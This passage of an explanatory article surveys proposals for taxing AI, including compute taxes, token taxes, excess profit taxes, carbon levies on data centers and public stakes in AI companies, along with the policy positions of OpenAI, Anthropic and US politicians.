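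Korinek also has an unpaid position on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which sells AI services to businesses and consumers. The Brookings article discloses this and states that Anthropic had no input and no right to review the recommendations. Exempting business use would spare Anthropic tax on a large part of its sales. But the exemption is standard in VAT, and economists with no link to an AI company recommend it too.

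Korinek has also argued for taxing automation. In work with Joseph Stiglitz, he argued that taxing labor-replacing technology could lead inventors to develop tools that help workers instead, which may be worthwhile when redistribution is costly. This approach stops working once machines have made most labor nearly worthless.

### Taxes on chips and computing power

A compute tax applies to AI chips or to the processing done on them. The Nobel-winning economist Simon Johnson called it a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht quotes Johnson and replies that the tax would slow automation but is among the worst ways to raise money.

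The main objection, as with a robot tax, is that firms would pass the cost along the supply chain. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that customers would pay a hidden tax that depended on how many stages of production an item went through. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) traces the idea to Bill Gates' 2017 proposal for a robot tax and rejects it for similar reasons.

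The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* identifies a conflict between two goals of an AI tax, slowing AI and raising money. A tax that raises a lot of money probably isn't slowing AI much, because slowing AI a lot leaves less of it to tax. The base of a tax on the computing power used for training also shrinks as companies learn to train models more efficiently.

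Supporters can reply that advanced chips are easier to count than software because they are physical, expensive and made by only a few companies. This advantage helps only countries with data centers, since a country that rents AI from abroad has few chips to tax. Taxing chips heavily may also drive the next data center to a neighboring country.

### Token taxes

A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that an AI model reads or writes. AI companies already bill many customers by the token, so a government could add a tax to those bills. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI companies might pay about 3% of their revenue to the government, and acknowledged that this was against his economic interest.

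Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has proposed a bill to tax tokens. Gates now supports the idea too, according to a New York Times interview with Casar quoted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*. McElroy (2026) reported in *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* that a think tank in Britain has suggested a token tax as a future source of revenue.

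At 3%, the tax would do little to replace taxes on pay. AI companies would need $1.8 trillion in taxable sales for it to raise 1% of the US federal government's $5.40 trillion in yearly receipts. A higher rate would raise more money but discourage more use of AI.

A token tax also depends on what counts as a token. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, asks how anyone would identify a single token. Models split text in different ways, and one model may use many more tokens than another to answer the same question. A fixed charge per token would also become a larger share of the price as AI got cheaper. A tax of ten cents per million tokens adds 1% to a price of $10 but doubles a price of ten cents.

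Setting the token tax as a percentage of the bill avoids both problems but makes it a sales tax on AI. If it applies to businesses as well as consumers, it has the same flaw as a compute tax. If it exempts businesses, it collects nothing directly from a firm that replaces its staff with AI.

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) consider a token tax better than a robot tax. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, not where the servers are, so countries that use AI would get the revenue. But like the digital services tax in the last section, a 3% token tax would recover only a small part of the lost taxes on pay.

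Irwin and colleagues also expect that governments could enforce the tax with systems that track large amounts of computing power. Enforcement would be harder when a firm downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers, because there is no sale to tax. A token tax could encourage firms to switch to such models.

### Excess profit taxes

An excess profit tax applies only to profit above a set return on the money invested. Suppose a company has invested $1 billion and earns a profit of $400 million, and the law treats 10% as a normal return. A 30% tax on the extra $300 million raises $90 million on top of ordinary corporate tax. In 2024 IMF staff were open to such a tax, though they opposed special taxes on AI. An excess profit tax would apply to any very profitable company, so officials would not have to decide what counts as AI.

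Risky investments make it hard to set the right base for a tax on excess profits. Suppose investors put $100 million into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail, and the tenth returns $1.1 billion. The investors have earned 10% overall, an ordinary return. But the successful company has an excess profit of $990 million, and a 50% tax on it would take $495 million and leave the investors with a loss of $395 million. They would not have invested if they had expected the tax.

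The government could fix this by paying 50% of the other nine companies' shortfalls, which also add up to $990 million. It would then collect nothing overall, which is correct because the ten investments together earned no rent. Korinek and Lockwood agree that gains and losses need equal treatment, but they consider it difficult in practice, and few governments would want to pay failed start-ups.

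AI developers would also pay little at first. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable, so they owe no federal corporate income tax, according to Ramzanali. An excess profit tax would fall on companies that already make money from the boom, such as the chipmaker Nvidia. Some of these companies are among the largest beneficiaries of existing tax breaks. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, according to an estimate Ramzanali cites.

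Sarah Saadoun of Human Rights Watch wants to use taxes on AI profits to help people harmed by rapid change. In *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (2026), she presents the UN tax negotiations as a chance to tax multinational technology companies better. Unless international tax rules change, most of the revenue would go to the United States and other countries where AI companies report their profits.

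### Energy and carbon levies on data centers

A carbon tax has a different justification. When a data center runs on electricity from coal or gas, the emissions harm other people through climate change and air pollution. A tax equal to the cost of that harm makes the economy more efficient even if the government doesn't need the money. IMF staff supported taxing these emissions in their 2024 paper on AI.

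Two IMF economists, Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon-Lin, worked out a version for electricity that August. They suggested 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 5.2 cents if the tax also covered harm from local air pollution, and estimated that it could raise as much as $18 billion a year worldwide. At the higher rate, a data center drawing 100 megawatts all year would pay about $46 million.

A tax on emissions is better than a tax on electricity because it rewards operators for using cleaner power. Taxing only data centers makes little sense, since a ton of carbon from a steelworks does the same harm. It could also push data centers to countries with dirtier electricity. If operators switched to clean power, the carbon tax would achieve its goal but its revenue would disappear, so it can't replace taxes on pay.

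American debate is mostly about ending existing tax breaks. In August 2026 Ron Wyden of Oregon, the top Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, circulated a draft that would stop data centers from deducting the full price of equipment at once, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. States also exempt many data centers from sales tax. The Tax Foundation objects in *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* that data centers already bring in a lot of local tax and may go elsewhere if a place taxes them badly. A data center that pays no sales tax on its servers may still be a town's largest payer of property tax.

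### Public stakes in AI companies

Governments could also become part owners of AI companies. On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. He proposed a one-time tax that would give the public half of the shares in leading AI companies, according to a New York Times article quoted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: How to Tax AI*. The shares would go into a fund modeled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil money.

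A company can pay such a tax in new shares instead of cash. If it has 1 billion shares, it could issue another 1 billion to the fund, which would leave existing shareholders with half the company. The public would receive no income until the company paid dividends or the fund sold shares, which could take years if the company is still unprofitable.

The idea came from two law professors, Sarah Polcz and Jeremy Bearer-Friend. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), they call a tax the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. In LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, they also say they want the public to have a voice inside the largest AI companies. An ordinary tax on profit gives the government money but no vote at shareholder meetings.

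In economic theory, a one-time levy on existing wealth does less harm than a yearly tax on returns, because the investment has already been made. But the levy can still discourage future investment, because once a government has taken half of the leading AI companies, investors in robotics or medicine may fear the same. Korinek and Lockwood consider such levies impractical for this reason. Alaska is also an imperfect model, because its oil was on state land, whereas private investors paid for the AI companies.

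Korinek and Lockwood would prefer a fund that invests in AI companies. The fund would earn little if AI stalled and a lot if AI replaced many workers, so it would act as insurance against a fall in revenue from taxes on wages. But a government that buys $50 billion of shares at the market price has to raise or borrow that money first, and could lose much of it in a crash.

They also discuss two private versions. Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to share exceptionally large profits. This costs taxpayers nothing, but companies can choose not to sign. Under universal basic capital, every citizen directly owns shares in AI companies.

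### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

In 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. It calls for taxes "related to automated labor" and higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. OpenAI also wants tax incentives for firms that keep and retrain workers, and a public wealth fund that would pay returns directly to citizens. AI companies and the government would provide the fund's initial money. The paper gives no tax rates and doesn't explain how governments would collect a tax on automated labor.

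OpenAI has a commercial interest in these proposals. A higher corporate income tax would cost it nothing while it makes no profit, but would cost profitable competitors such as Google a lot. A tax on automated labor is more clearly against OpenAI's interest, because it could fall on the company's customers and reduce its sales, but this proposal is also the vaguest. In the same paper, OpenAI asks the government to speed up the expansion of the energy infrastructure it needs for its data centers. PYMNTS reports that the website Tech Policy Press called the paper a "policymercial".

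Anthropic published a collection of policy ideas in October 2025, after bringing researchers together to discuss them. The collection included work by Korinek and Lockwood on taxing tokens, robots and digital services. Anthropic acknowledged that such taxes would directly affect its revenue, and it has not committed to paying any of them voluntarily. It has committed $10 million to research on AI's economic effects.

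In their January 2026 paper, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing robots mainly in the second stage, when AI systems own them. The Tax Foundation's short account of that collection can give the wrong impression of their views, because it describes them as advocating taxes on robots as well as on tokens and robot services.

### Politicians' plans and their prospects

Sanders is the best-known American politician to support a robot tax. In an earlier report, he proposed an excise tax on automating technology and an end to the full deduction for equipment, using Acemoglu's argument that the tax code favors machines. Both measures would cover physical robots and software, so they come close to the general robot tax that IMF staff reject. His later plan for public ownership would have little effect on whether firms choose workers or AI, because it taxes the owners of AI companies and not the companies'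 customers.

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, has proposed an AI Horizon Fund that the industry would pay for. He has not chosen a tax, but his options include taxing AI companies' profits or revenue. A tax on revenue would apply even to companies that make no profit, though it could push a struggling company closer to bankruptcy.

None of these plans is close to becoming law. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills on all subjects by June 2026, but few were making progress, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. The sponsors of the main tax plans are also in the minority party or, like Sanders, vote with it.

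Voters seem more receptive. In one October poll that Ramzanali cites, 64% of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. In another, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI to fund help for workers. A political group published the second poll, and few people would object to helping workers. Neither figure measures support for a tax that would raise the price of voters' own AI subscriptions.

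### The forum in Bangkok

The IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026 included a forum called "Rethinking Taxation for the AI Era". Bangkokbiznews reports that the organizers asked where governments should tax the profits of large technology companies, whether to tax labor or capital more heavily, and whether to introduce special taxes on computing power, energy or AI subscriptions.

Adrian Brown of the Windfall Trust used the trust's simulations to warn about lost revenue. He said taxes on capital provide only about 15% of government revenue in the average OECD country, so they would have to grow a lot to replace taxes on work. He also warned that AI could weaken consumption taxes by making some services very cheap or free. That is also a problem for Korinek and Lockwood's first stage.

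The debate was partly about whether to tax AI directly or change the balance between existing taxes on labor and capital. Georgieva endorsed none of the special taxes in her post.
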